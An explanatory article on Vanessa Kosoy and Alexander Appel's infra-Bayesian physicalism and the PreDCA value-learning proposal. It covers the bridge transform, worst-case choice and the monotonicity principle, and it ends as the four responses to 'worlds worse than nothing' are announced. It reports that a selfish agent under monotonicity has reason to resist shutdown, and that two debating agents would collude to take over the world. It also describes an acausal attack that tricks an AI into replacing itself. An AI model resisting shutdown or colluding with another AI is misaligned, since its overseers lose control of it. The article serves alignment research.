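# Infra-Bayesian physicalism and PreDCA: Vanessa Kosoy's theory of embedded agents and her value-learning proposal

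## Why would an agent need beliefs about which computations the universe runs?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it online in November 2021. Such an agent has beliefs about which computations the physical world runs, and its values are also about those computations. In 2022 Kosoy built on the theory to propose PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a design for an AI that would find its user among the running computations, infer what the user values and act on those values. By 2026 the two were known as Formal Computational Realism and Computational Superimitation.

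Kosoy worked in software engineering before AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when the theory appeared. IBP is part of a wider research programme, which Kosoy summarises in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could prove that an AI design is aligned, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure. They would then only have to worry about whether the proof's assumptions hold.

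### AIXI and its boundary

The programme starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment ν, meaning every program that could turn its actions into percepts, and mixes their predictions:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions), with w(ν) roughly 2^(−K(ν))

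Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the formula is a version of Occam's razor. AIXI then takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a precisely defined ideal that theorists can criticize.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and never suspects that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such an agent Alexei and contrasts it with Emmy, who lives inside her environment and is made of the same pieces as everything else in it. Agents like Alexei are called Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. Any real AI is in Emmy's position. Naturalized induction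 is MIRI's name for the problem of how an agent in that position should form beliefs about the world and its own place there.

### What goes wrong for a Cartesian agent

Physics describes the world from nobody's point of view. A theory of quantum fields contains nothing about the pixels of a particular camera, so AIXI has to add a bridge rule, which translates the fields into its own pixels and its motor commands back into the fields. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the 2021 post that sets out the theory, think that this rule probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics do. An agent that favours short hypotheses therefore starts out giving the true one a lower probability. It also starts out considering itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, since a bridge rule to the dust is about as long.

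An IBP agent's hypotheses describe the universe without reference to the agent's sensors. To connect them with its evidence, the agent uses its own source code, which a program can know. It asks whether the universe in a given hypothesis runs that code, and on which inputs. If the universe runs the code with a view of a red room as input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Beliefs about which computations the universe runs therefore replace the bridge rule, through an operation that Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform.

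Speaking to Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy illustrated a related fault with a towel. Someone throws it over the AI's camera and every pixel turns black. In terms of pixels this is a very simple event. A hypothesis on which ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, and the fine-structure constant then changes, is barely longer than ordinary physics, so a Cartesian agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because nothing in the laws of nature singles out that camera. An IBP hypothesis with the same exception would have to single out the agent in physical terms, and Kosoy and Appel put the price of that at roughly the length of the agent's source code. (By that reckoning an agent with a very short program would get less protection.)

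Cartesian agents also cannot learn anything from the fact that they exist. For people, the theory of evolution gains support from explaining how we got here, and it also helps us predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. AIXI takes its own existence as given, and its hypotheses don't include a time before it existed. An IBP hypothesis can contain no copy of the agent, one copy, or several. Hypotheses on which the agent probably exists have more influence on its choice of policy. Hypotheses with so many copies that every possible history occurs somewhere have little influence, because the agent's choice then hardly changes the outcome.

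AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, but people also care about things they never observe, such as how many others have malaria. A goal about the world can be converted into a goal about observations by taking an expected value, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies three problems with this. First, keeping the computation feasible and proving guarantees require assumptions about the goal, and assumptions that are natural for a goal about the world are hard to justify for its translation into observations. Second, the expected value averages over different possible universes, so a guarantee about the converted goal may not hold for the original goal in the actual universe. Third, agents with different sensors would have no common domain in which to compare their goals, which makes it hard even to say that an AI and its user want the same thing. A comment under *Responses to All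 Criticisms of AIXI*, a 2025 defence of the model, replies that reward-seeking is an accident of AIXI's history and that a broad class of utility functions would also work. This answers the complaint about rewards but does not by itself give agents with different sensors a shared object to value. IBP does, by defining value over computations and their outputs, which do not depend on anyone's sensors.

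### Kappa and Mu

The oddest fault comes from the bridge rule. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described the general problem earlier, and Kosoy and Appel illustrate it with two characters. People on Earth deploy Kappa, a superintelligent Cartesian AI. Mu, a superintelligence in a purely hypothetical universe with simple laws, wants to influence our universe. Mu works out what Kappa is likely to observe, simulates those observations, and writes the result somewhere very easy to describe, such as in the spins of certain electrons.

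Kappa now has two rival explanations of its percepts. One consists of our universe (U bits) and the bridge rule to Kappa's sensors (B bits). The other consists of Mu's universe (M bits) and a short instruction for where to read and write data in it (C bits). The odds in favour of the simulation are about 2^((U + B) − (M + C)) to one. Mu's intelligence and its work in locating Kappa's sensors add no bits to the second explanation. As Appel explains in *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* (2021), a very short program can unfold into an enormous computation, and K counts only the program's length. If the second explanation is a hundred bits shorter, the figure Kosoy used with Filan, the odds are 2^100, or about 10^30, to one.

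Mu keeps the simulation faithful until a moment it chooses. Then it changes the simulation so that, for example, something wonderful happens if Kappa replaces itself with a certain other program, and a catastrophe happens if it doesn't. Kappa's next real observation would refute this, but by then the other program has taken over. This is called an acausal attack because no signal passes between the two universes, and Mu influences Kappa only through Kappa's beliefs about Mu.

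A commenter under Appel's post objected that there are far fewer simple universes than complicated ones, so the attackers could reach only a tiny share of possible targets. Appel had addressed a version of this objection in the post, arguing that a universe stands out as a target if an AIXI-like agent is about to gain control of its future. Another commenter pointed out that Mu need not choose a target in advance, since it could work out from the incoming data which universe they come from.

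Cole Wyeth, who had long doubted the argument, partly accepts it in *Changing My Mind About Christiano's Malign Prior Argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI, gives no special weight to the possibility that it is running on a computer, and Wyeth grants that this mistake may leave it open to attack. But for an attack to work, the attacker's universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly early. That life must care a great deal about other mathematical universes and have vast computing power to spare, and the victim must be able to reason about it in return. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably harmless in practice. That seems fair, because the argument is still informal and identifies a real gap in AIXI without establishing that an attacker could exploit it.

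Kosoy and Appel say that attacks on IBP agents remain possible. But without a bridge rule, the true hypothesis no longer has the disadvantage that Mu exploits. The simulation should therefore no longer be overwhelmingly likely, so defences such as the one in PreDCA might work.

### Would enough data make up for it?

A defender of AIXI can reply that all this fuss concerns a fixed cost. The mixture ξ contains every computable environment, so for each ν it satisfies ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) on any data x, a property known as dominance. Taking logarithms gives

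−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν)

The left side is the mixture's total prediction error in bits, and it exceeds the error of the best hypothesis by at most K(ν), however long the data run. If physics and the bridge rule together take a thousand bits to specify, the agent makes at most a thousand bits' worth of extra mistakes. A camera records that much data in an instant. Kosoy and Appel concede that a bridge rule is short compared with a full specification of the state of the universe.

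Part of Kosoy and Appel's answer is that agents have to act as well as predict. In a game where an agent earns a reward only by typing the right n-digit binary password, the password holds about n bits of information, but finding it takes on the order of 2^n attempts, or about a million for twenty digits. An agent that always predicts failure will rarely be wrong, but it will earn almost nothing. Description length can therefore badly understate learning time. However, bridge rules may not behave like passwords, because a camera gives evidence about its bridge rule at every step, while a wrong password reveals almost nothing. Kosoy's 2023 overview also attributes the problem with password games to how theorists define their guarantees, not to AIXI. Kosoy and Appel had not proved in their 2021 post that their own agents learn faster.

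Their other point about learning speed is harder to dismiss. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Once the agent has discarded the hopeless hypotheses, the few that remain may agree on almost every prediction. If Mu's simulation is among them with a 500-bit advantage, ordinary data will not rule it out before the prediction that matters. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly observed that a predictor with its own goals can wait as long as it likes before making the one false prediction that serves them. So the bound largely answers the complaint about complexity but does little to answer the one about acausal attacks.

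A second defence of AIXI relies on dominance. A selfish IBP agent, one that values only its own experiences, is equivalent to a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior. If AIXI's prior dominates every computable prior, it should dominate that one too, and AIXI should learn to behave like a physicalist. Kosoy and Appel reply that the unusual prior contains the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so its version of this prior is not computable. Computable agents do have source code, but Kosoy and Appel cite a result that an agent's intelligence, measured against the Solomonoff prior, is limited by the complexity of its program. A very intelligent Cartesian agent therefore has a long program, gives physicalism a tiny prior weight, and needs a lot of data to arrive at it. The same holds in reverse for an IBP agent in a Cartesian world. Kosoy later softened the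 claim, telling Filan in 2022 that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might find a short version of its own code there and discover physicalism unaided.

Dominance also guarantees less about actions than about predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of the universal machine that defines program length can make AIXI misbehave drastically, although the same choice shifts the bounds for Solomonoff induction only by a constant. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct way to repair the boundary, which is to have the universal distribution predict the agent's own actions along with its percepts. They proved that in an environment that echoes each action back as the next percept, there are action sequences for which the repaired agent never converges on this trivial rule. A standard normalization of the distribution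 restores learning in all deterministic environments, and the problematic sequences are adversarial ones that the agent might never produce. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include machines with a special "reflective" oracle, so that its hypothesis class includes agents like itself. They describe IBP as a more extreme departure.

### Choosing with a set of distributions

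The "infra-Bayesian" half of the theory's name comes from a further difficulty for an agent inside the universe. Bayesian learning has good guarantees when the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. In an earlier AXRP interview, in March 2021, Kosoy told Filan that an embedded agent cannot meet this condition, because the world contains the agent, and an agent able to work with many hypotheses is too big to fit inside one of them. A paradox also arises, because an agent that could read a perfect prediction of its own behaviour could do the opposite.

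A Bayesian agent can fail even at easy tasks outside the realizable case. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, where the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent can represent. The agent might treat the odd-numbered bits as fair coin flips when two-thirds of them are zeros. Its errors about those bits can stop it from learning the pattern in the even-numbered ones.

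Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a closed convex set of probability distributions. For example, "all even bits are zero" is the set of every distribution that makes the even bits zero, regardless of how it treats the odd bits. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions within a set, which is called Knightian uncertainty, and it judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. It still has an ordinary prior over the sets and can learn which of them contains the true distribution.

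The worst-case rule changes decisions. Suppose an agent has to reach an island and believes only that the probability of the ferry running today is between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent can take a slow private boat and be certain to arrive 4 hours late, or wait for the ferry and arrive on time if it runs and 6 hours late if it doesn't.

| Probability that the ferry runs | Expected delay, ferry | Delay, private boat |
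| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 4.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 0.375 (midpoint) | 3.75 hours | 4 hours |
| 0.45 | 3.3 hours | 4 hours |

A Bayesian who settles on the midpoint waits for the ferry. The infra-Bayesian compares the worst cases, 4.2 hours for the ferry and 4 for the boat, and takes the boat. If the true probability is 0.45, it loses 0.7 hours on average by being cautious. In return, it has a guarantee that holds for every probability in the interval, whether or not the midpoint is a good guess.

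The rule also works when something in the world predicts the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which holds $1,000. The agent cannot simulate the predictor, so it leaves the prediction open, but it treats any outcome in which the prediction is wrong as impossible, so that outcome cannot be the worst case. The worst case is then a million dollars for taking only the closed box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes only the closed box. In its plain form, however, the method fails on some variants where the result depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero.

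IBP puts these sets in a slightly different form. On a finite set X of outcomes, a contribution is a function θ that gives each outcome a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. An ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every smaller one: if θ is in Θ and θ′(x) ≤ θ(x) for every x, then θ′ is in Θ as well. Given a loss function f, the quantity the agent tries to keep low, its worst-case value is

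Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) f(x)

In the ferry example, a is the weight on "runs" and b is the weight on "does not run". Θ consists of all pairs (a, b) at or below (p, 1 − p) for some p between 0.3 and 0.45. The extra pairs do not change the decision, because delays are never negative. Shrinking a weight therefore cannot raise the loss, and the worst cases are still 4.2 and 4.

The smaller measures let the agent suppose that something is true. To suppose that the ferry runs, it keeps only the members of Θ that give zero weight to "does not run". None of the original distributions qualifies, since each gives that outcome at least 0.55. The smaller measures (a, 0), with a up to 0.45, qualify, and their size reflects how likely the supposition was to begin with. If a supposition contradicts the hypothesis altogether, only the zero measure remains. Its loss is zero, so it never becomes the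 worst case. This is how the notation represents the impossible branch in Newcomb's problem.

Kosoy and Appel apply the same device to mathematics. An IBP hypothesis is an ultracontribution jointly over physical states and the outputs of programs. One of those programs is the agent itself, which cannot treat its own output as settled while it is still deciding. Because the hypothesis leaves that output open, the agent can suppose different outputs and check whether the physical world would differ.

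## How does the theory determine which computations are realized, and how does its agent choose?

If an agent has a computer and a finite list of programs it could run, a computational universe γ assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four members. Most members of Γ assign a wrong output to at least one program. The theory includes them because an agent that hasn't done a calculation can't rule out the wrong answers.

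A hypothesis also needs a finite set Φ of states that the physical world could be in. Φ can differ between hypotheses, since one may describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields. A physicalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution Θ on Γ × Φ, the set of all pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. Θ can therefore express beliefs that tie mathematics to physics, such as "if this program outputs 1, the screen will probably show 1". Θ must contain at least one full probability distribution.

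### What a physical state reveals about programs

The theory links physics back to programs with a subset α of Γ. This subset contains every computational universe compatible with the physical world. If every γ in α gives 63 for the program that multiplies 7 by 9, then something in the world depends on the answer. Perhaps someone typed the multiplication into a calculator, or laid out 63 stones in a 7-by-9 grid. If some members of α give 63 and others give 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer.

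A program counts as realized when all members of α agree on its output. The world runs nothing on the list if α is the whole of Γ, and everything on it if α has a single member. In intermediate cases, α might contain only the universes where two programs' outputs match, which establishes that the outputs are equal without determining what they are. If a program has three possible outputs, α might exclude just one.

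Under this definition, a computation is realized if the world depends on the program's output, regardless of the steps that led to it. The grid of stones therefore counts even though nobody carried out a multiplication.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes Θ and returns Br(Θ), an ultracontribution on triples (γ, α, x), where x is a physical state. A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

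1. θ(γ, α, x) > 0 only if γ ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(γ′, x) = Σ θ(γ, α, x), summed over all γ and α with s(γ) = γ′ and γ′ ∈ α.

The first condition requires the actual computational universe to be one that the physical world does not rule out. The second uses the function s to replace each computational universe with another, while x and α stay fixed. It discards any case where the replacement falls outside α, and the hypothesis must still allow whatever remains. Two outputs can therefore be indistinguishable under θ only if the hypothesis permits the same physical outcomes, with the same weights, under either output.

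For example, say a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A screen shows 0 with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if the output is 1.

| Screen shows | Probability if the program outputs 0 | Probability if the program outputs 1 | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

θ can put a weight of at most 0.4 on "unrealized", meaning α = {0, 1}. If s sends everything to output 0, all the unrealized weight survives because α contains 0, and the hypothesis allows at most 0.9 for a screen showing 0 and 0.1 for a screen showing 1. If s sends everything to output 1, the limits are 0.3 and 0.7. The unrealized weight must satisfy both pairs of limits, so it is at most 0.3 for a screen showing 0 and 0.1 for a screen showing 1, which add up to 0.4.

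The gap between the two columns, 0.6, is their total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Kosoy and Appel prove that if the agent is completely uncertain about the output of a single two-output program, the highest probability that the program is unrealized is 1 minus this distance, here 0.4. This matches a natural reading of the screen, in which it runs the program and displays the result with probability 0.6, and otherwise ignores the program and shows 0 three times out of four. The probability of showing 0 is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 in the first column and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 in the second.

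The 0.4 is only an upper limit. The transform also contains contributions on which the program is certainly realized, because a closer look at the screen might reveal a faint flicker that depends on the output. We can use the original transform to establish that a program is running, but never to rule it out.

Kosoy and Appel offer the tampering test as an intuition and justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, raises a mild concern that condition 2 ignores the internal structure of Γ. Each member of Γ is a list of outputs for separate programs, but condition 2 uses every function from Γ to itself. A better definition may therefore exist.

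When physical states form a continuum, whether a program is realized can change abruptly. For example, a pointer might rest at position 0 if the program outputs 0 and at position ε if it outputs 1. For any ε above 0, however small, the two outcomes are perfectly distinguishable and the program is fully realized. At ε = 0, it can be unrealized. The transform is continuous on finite sets, and Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker form of continuity to hold on infinite sets, but that would not remove the jump.

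### Why mixing can erase a computation

Suppose one hypothesis holds that the screen copies the program's output, and another that the screen inverts it. Under either hypothesis, the program is certainly realized, because anyone who knew the wiring could read the output off the screen. Averaging the two with equal weights gives a single hypothesis under which the screen shows 0 half the time, whether the output is 0 or 1. The two columns of the table are then identical, so the distance between them is zero and the program can be unrealized with probability 1. Similarly, a message encrypted with a coin toss can't be recovered if the toss left no record.

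An agent shouldn't conclude that a program may not be running just because the agent is unsure how the screen works. The theory avoids this inference by transforming each hypothesis separately and then mixing the results. Kosoy and Appel show that this method is equivalent to giving each hypothesis its own separate set of physical states, so that the state records which hypothesis is true.

The same example illustrates the refinement property. Let t be a map that discards detail from a physical state, such as one that keeps the screen and forgets the wiring. Then, with t acting on the physical part,

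t(Br(Θ)) ⊆ Br(t(Θ))

Transforming a detailed description and then discarding detail leaves no more possibilities open than discarding the detail first. A description that includes the wiring establishes that the program is realized, while one that covers only the screen leaves this open. More detail can reveal further computations, but it never removes one that a coarser description established. Kosoy and Appel want this property because an agent's physics will improve as it learns, and each improvement should narrow its beliefs about what the universe runs. An agent that firmly concluded from a coarse description that some program was absent might later have to retract that conclusion. For this reason, the transform limits which programs could be unrealized but doesn't establish that any particular program is. The same requirement leads to the monotonicity principle, the theory's most contested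 constraint on values.

Adding a more detailed state reveals no further computations if that state depends on the program only through the coarse one, as a photograph of the screen depends on the program only through what the screen shows.

### Why ordinary probabilities won't do

When a commenter asked whether a simpler, Bayesian version of the theory could work, Kosoy replied that the transform degenerates on Bayesian hypotheses, so that more or less every program is always running.

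The screen example shows why. Suppose the screen ignores the program, and the agent assigns probability one half to each of the program's outputs. Θ then contains a single distribution and everything smaller. Take a θ in the transform whose weights add up to 1, and suppose it puts some weight on "unrealized, output 1". The tampering test moves that weight to output 0. But output 0 already has weight one half, the most that Θ permits, so its new total is too high and the test fails. The same argument rules out weight on "unrealized, output 0". Every θ in the transform whose weights add up to 1 therefore treats the program as realized, even though the screen ignores it. Under Knightian uncertainty, Θ lets either output take the whole weight, so this limit doesn't apply.

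This fits the intuition that asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2 makes little sense for someone who already knows the answer. To ask whether the world depends on a computation's output, the agent must be able to consider other outputs. The same applies to the agent's own output, which its hypotheses leave open.

### How the agent chooses

A policy π assigns an action to every history, or sequence of past actions and observations. If G is the agent's program, each γ specifies, among other things, the program's output G(h) on every history h, which is what the agent would do after h. The agent evaluates a policy in four steps.

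1. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis Θᵢ in its prior and discards the physical states, leaving beliefs about pairs (γ, α).
2. It mixes the results using the prior weights ζ(i), which gives Λ = Σ ζ(i) Br(Θᵢ).
3. It keeps the contributions in Λ that put all their weight on pairs consistent with π. Call the set of those pairs C(π).
4. It computes the worst-case loss, max Σ θ(γ, α) L(γ, α), over the contributions that remain.

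The best policy minimizes this number. The loss function L takes γ and α as inputs. Because these mean the same thing in every hypothesis, the agent's values still apply when the physics changes.

Suppose the program in the screen example is the agent itself, choosing between 0 and 1. Its loss is 0.2 if the world runs it and it chooses 0, 0.5 if the world runs it and it chooses 1, and 1 if the world doesn't run it. In the worst case, the weight on the world not running it is at its maximum, 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 for choosing 0 and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 for choosing 1, so the agent chooses 0.

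If we add a second, equally likely hypothesis in which the screen ignores the agent, its worst-case loss is 1 whatever the agent does, so the totals become 0.76 and 0.85. The agent still chooses 0, and the second hypothesis doesn't affect the decision. This is what Kosoy meant when she told Filan that an agent can more or less safely ignore a world that doesn't contain it.

### Which histories the agent answers for

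Step 3 depends on what "consistent with π" means. Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious definition, that G(h) = π(h) for every history h, because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself with fake memories. For example, someone could start a copy that remembers pressing a red button, even though the agent's program would never have pressed it. An agent that had to plan for such copies could never rely on its memory, so it could not learn anything.

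The alternative, called fair, requires G(h) = π(h) only when h passes two tests. First, every earlier decision recorded in h must be a realized computation with the recorded result, so every member of α must assign that action to G on the history up to that point. The copy with the red button fails this test. Second, what h records about the agent's computer must be compatible with γ. If the agent remembers running a program and reading the answer 5, then γ must assign 5 to that program.

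A faithful simulation of the agent passes both tests, because its memories of its own decisions are accurate. The agent therefore chooses for its simulated copies too, which is how the theory handles predictors. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. Their one supporting result is that C(π) depends only on what π does in histories that π could have produced. They wanted a proof that agents using the definition learn well, but didn't have one.

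### Recovering the Cartesian case

If the theory is right, it should agree with ordinary reinforcement learning when a clean boundary separates the agent from its environment. To check this, Kosoy and Appel start with a Cartesian hypothesis, which maps each policy to a set of distributions over complete sequences of actions and observations. They use those sequences as the physical states and leave the policy completely uncertain.

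If the agent goes left, sees a red room and then goes right, this sequence shows what G does at the start and after seeing red, but not what G would have done in a green room. So α contains every policy that agrees with the sequence. Under the bridge transform, the realized decisions are exactly those that occurred, and each policy's loss is the same as in the Cartesian calculation.

When the agent's computer can also run other programs, the result further assumes that those programs aren't entangled with the agent, meaning that their outputs don't restrict which policies are open to it. An agent that runs simulations of itself violates this assumption. Under IBP, it should expect to experience those simulations, whereas a Cartesian agent would treat them as output on a screen.

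The agreement also fails in some problems with predictors. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never arises outside the simulation, the agent can incur the loss attached to that situation. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact that unselfish agents should be able to avoid, but they leave the problem for later work. It seems more like a direct consequence of valuing computations wherever they run than an error, and anyone who accepts that premise may not want to avoid it.

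### Quantum mechanics

So far Φ has been a set of definite states, but quantum mechanics doesn't provide one. A formula called the Born rule gives the probability of each result of each possible measurement, but quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for many pairs of measurements, such as position and momentum. In the standard Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement makes the quantum state "collapse" to match the observed result. In the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses and every result occurs in some branch, so it is hard to say what the probabilities are probabilities of.

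*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent with a memory tape that acts on a quantum environment and records what it sees. The combined system never collapses. A physical state lists a result for every possible measurement of that system. The results of each measurement follow the Born rule, but the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the results of different measurements correlate. The bridge transform determines which versions of the agent the world runs and what history each has recorded.

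Several versions of the agent can coexist, as in many-worlds, but the theory also assigns probabilities to sets of branches. These can differ from the Copenhagen probabilities even for a single quantum bit. The highest probability that no version of the agent experiences an event is close to 1 if the event is very unlikely by the Born rule, and close to 0 if it is very likely. The best achievable average losses under IBP and Copenhagen also converge over a long run, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other. If its first observation traps it for good, the losses can differ permanently, and the IBP agent is typically more optimistic than the Copenhagen one.

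The theories lead to different choices in a version of a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend believes the first measurement caused a collapse, the friend's predictions for Wigner's result conflict with Wigner's own. In the version where the friend's loss depends on what Wigner sees, believing in collapse leads the friend to choose the wrong policy, whereas an IBP friend chooses the right one, as judged by someone who applies quantum mechanics to the whole laboratory.

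This is a demanding test, and it wasn't obvious in advance that the theory would pass. But the model assumes the Born rule and an explicit boundary between agent and environment, and the theory was supposed to work without such a boundary. A realistic version would have to derive the agent's place in the world from the physics, and nobody had formalized how to do that when the work appeared. The results also need rechecking for later versions of the bridge transform.

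### Is realization objective?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* asks what principled difference there is, if any, between a calculator and a rock. According to IBP, the calculator's display depends on the results of arithmetic in a way that the rock does not. But the bridge transform takes an agent's hypothesis as its input, and Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations the world runs.

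Their worry comes from one of their own theorems. If a hypothesis rules out every computational universe in which some mathematical statement is false, then every α in its transform rules them out too. So an agent that is certain of a program's output must regard the program as realized in every physical state it considers, even states that seem unrelated to the program, and realization then appears to depend on what the agent knows.

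Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned the fact, the world contains that information, at least in the agent's memory. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist should agree that the fact becomes part of the world when the first agent learns it. This reply works well for facts that an agent has learned, but it is less convincing for a hypothesis that describes a world without the agent, since no memory there could hold the information.

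The choice of Φ also seems subjective, but this causes fewer problems. If one agent describes the world in more detail than another, the refinement property ensures that the two don't contradict each other, though the first may know that a program is running when the second knows only that it might be. Kosoy has also suggested that the theory could perhaps do without Φ and start directly from beliefs about γ and α, because applying the transform again, with α as the physical state, adds nothing new.

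In 2021, Kosoy and Appel hoped for theorems showing that physicalist agents come to agree about which computations are realized, but had none. An AI that is supposed to share its user's loss function needs such agreement, because it and the user could have identical values and still want different things if they disagreed about which computations were realized.

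## What may such an agent value, and has the monotonicity problem been solved?

An IBP agent's loss function can depend only on the outputs of programs (γ) and on what the world reveals about those outputs (α). People mostly care about other things, such as their own comfort, other people or the amount of diamond in the world. Kosoy and Appel reject giving the agent such goals through a rule that translates physical states into familiar objects, such as quantum fields into paperclips. That would be another bridge rule, open to the same attacks by Mu and the same odd exceptions to physics, with red paperclips in place of black pixels. Their agent therefore values computations themselves, and a goal about objects becomes a goal about the programs that compute them.

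### Turning goals into loss functions

For a selfish agent, the relevant program is its own source code. Let ℓ(d) be the loss of a complete life d, meaning a full sequence of actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel convert it into

L(γ, α) = min over h of (max over d extending h of ℓ(d))

where h ranges over the histories that the agent experiences, because the world runs its program on them. The formula assumes that each history continues in the worst possible way, and then takes the best of the results.

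Suppose losses run from 0 to 1. If the world runs one copy of the agent through a complete life with a loss of 0.6, the total is 0.6. A second copy whose life has a loss of 0.1 lowers the total to 0.1, and a third with a loss of 0.9 doesn't change it. If the only copy stops halfway, and the worst way its life could have continued has a loss of 0.8, the total is 0.8, however good the first half was.

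Exact duplicates make no difference. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking where one would draw the line between one copy and two. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it is less clear how many there are if the servers stand side by side, if a single machine computes every byte twice to guard against errors, or if it has thicker wires.

An agent can also value something it never observes, such as gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule computes a cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a five-cell pattern that travels across the grid. To decide whether a universe contains gliders, the agent considers finite regions of the grid's history. A region counts as real if it meets two conditions:

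1. Along with each cell, it includes all the earlier cells that the cell's state depends on. There are 9 of these one step back and 25 two steps back.
2. The world runs the programs that compute the region's later cells from its earlier ones, and their outputs match the region.

The agent assumes the worst about everything outside the region, and its loss equals the loss of the best real region. A laptop running the Game of Life would satisfy the agent, as would anything else that runs the same computation.

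A preference for diamonds can be defined in much the same way. The designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and the agent wants the universe to run that theory's equations on a history containing plenty of diamond. The theory can be incomplete, since Knightian uncertainty can fill the gaps, but Kosoy and Appel did not know how to handle a theory with built-in randomness. They think human values are similarly defined by a "theory of people" implicit in our brains.

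This commits the agent to valuing a thing and a simulation of it equally. Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one, and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function can't really distinguish between them.

### Why the agent can't want a program not to run

The original bridge transform never rules out that further programs are running. If it allows some weight on (γ, α), it also allows that weight on (γ, α′) for any smaller set α′ that still contains γ, and a smaller set means that more is realized. The worst-case rule can always choose among these possibilities. So for any loss function L, define

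L*(γ, α) = max of L(γ, α′) over all α′ ⊆ α that contain γ

Kosoy and Appel prove that L and L* have the same worst-case value. L* can never rise when more is realized, so they require the same of every loss function, a requirement known as the monotonicity principle.

Suppose one program simulates a happy life and a separate program simulates a miserable one. A designer might choose the losses in the middle column below.

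| What the world runs | Intended loss L | Effective loss L* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Happy life only | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Miserable life only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent still wants the happy life to run, because running it lowers the agent's effective loss from 0.9 to 0.6. But it no longer cares whether the miserable life runs, since for all it knows, that program is running anyway. It would run the miserable life if doing so made the happy life even slightly more likely. Kosoy told Filan that there might be structure beneath the quantum fields that encodes many suffering people, and that an IBP agent can never rule this out.

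For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. Extra copies of itself can never make the outcome worse. Under the formula above, only the best-off copy counts, although Kosoy and Appel admit that the formula is somewhat arbitrary. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another, disconnected world can never make things worse.

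The principle also rules out pure conflict, because if L and −L both satisfy it, neither can depend on which computations the world runs. This matters for debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue against each other and only one can win. Kosoy points out that two IBP debaters would do better to cooperate, take over the world, and run each debater's program on the input "I won the debate".

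### Worlds worse than nothing

Most people think some possible worlds, such as a universe containing only torture, are worse than no world at all. An agent that obeys the monotonicity principle can't share that judgement. Kosoy and Appel offered four responses in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility.

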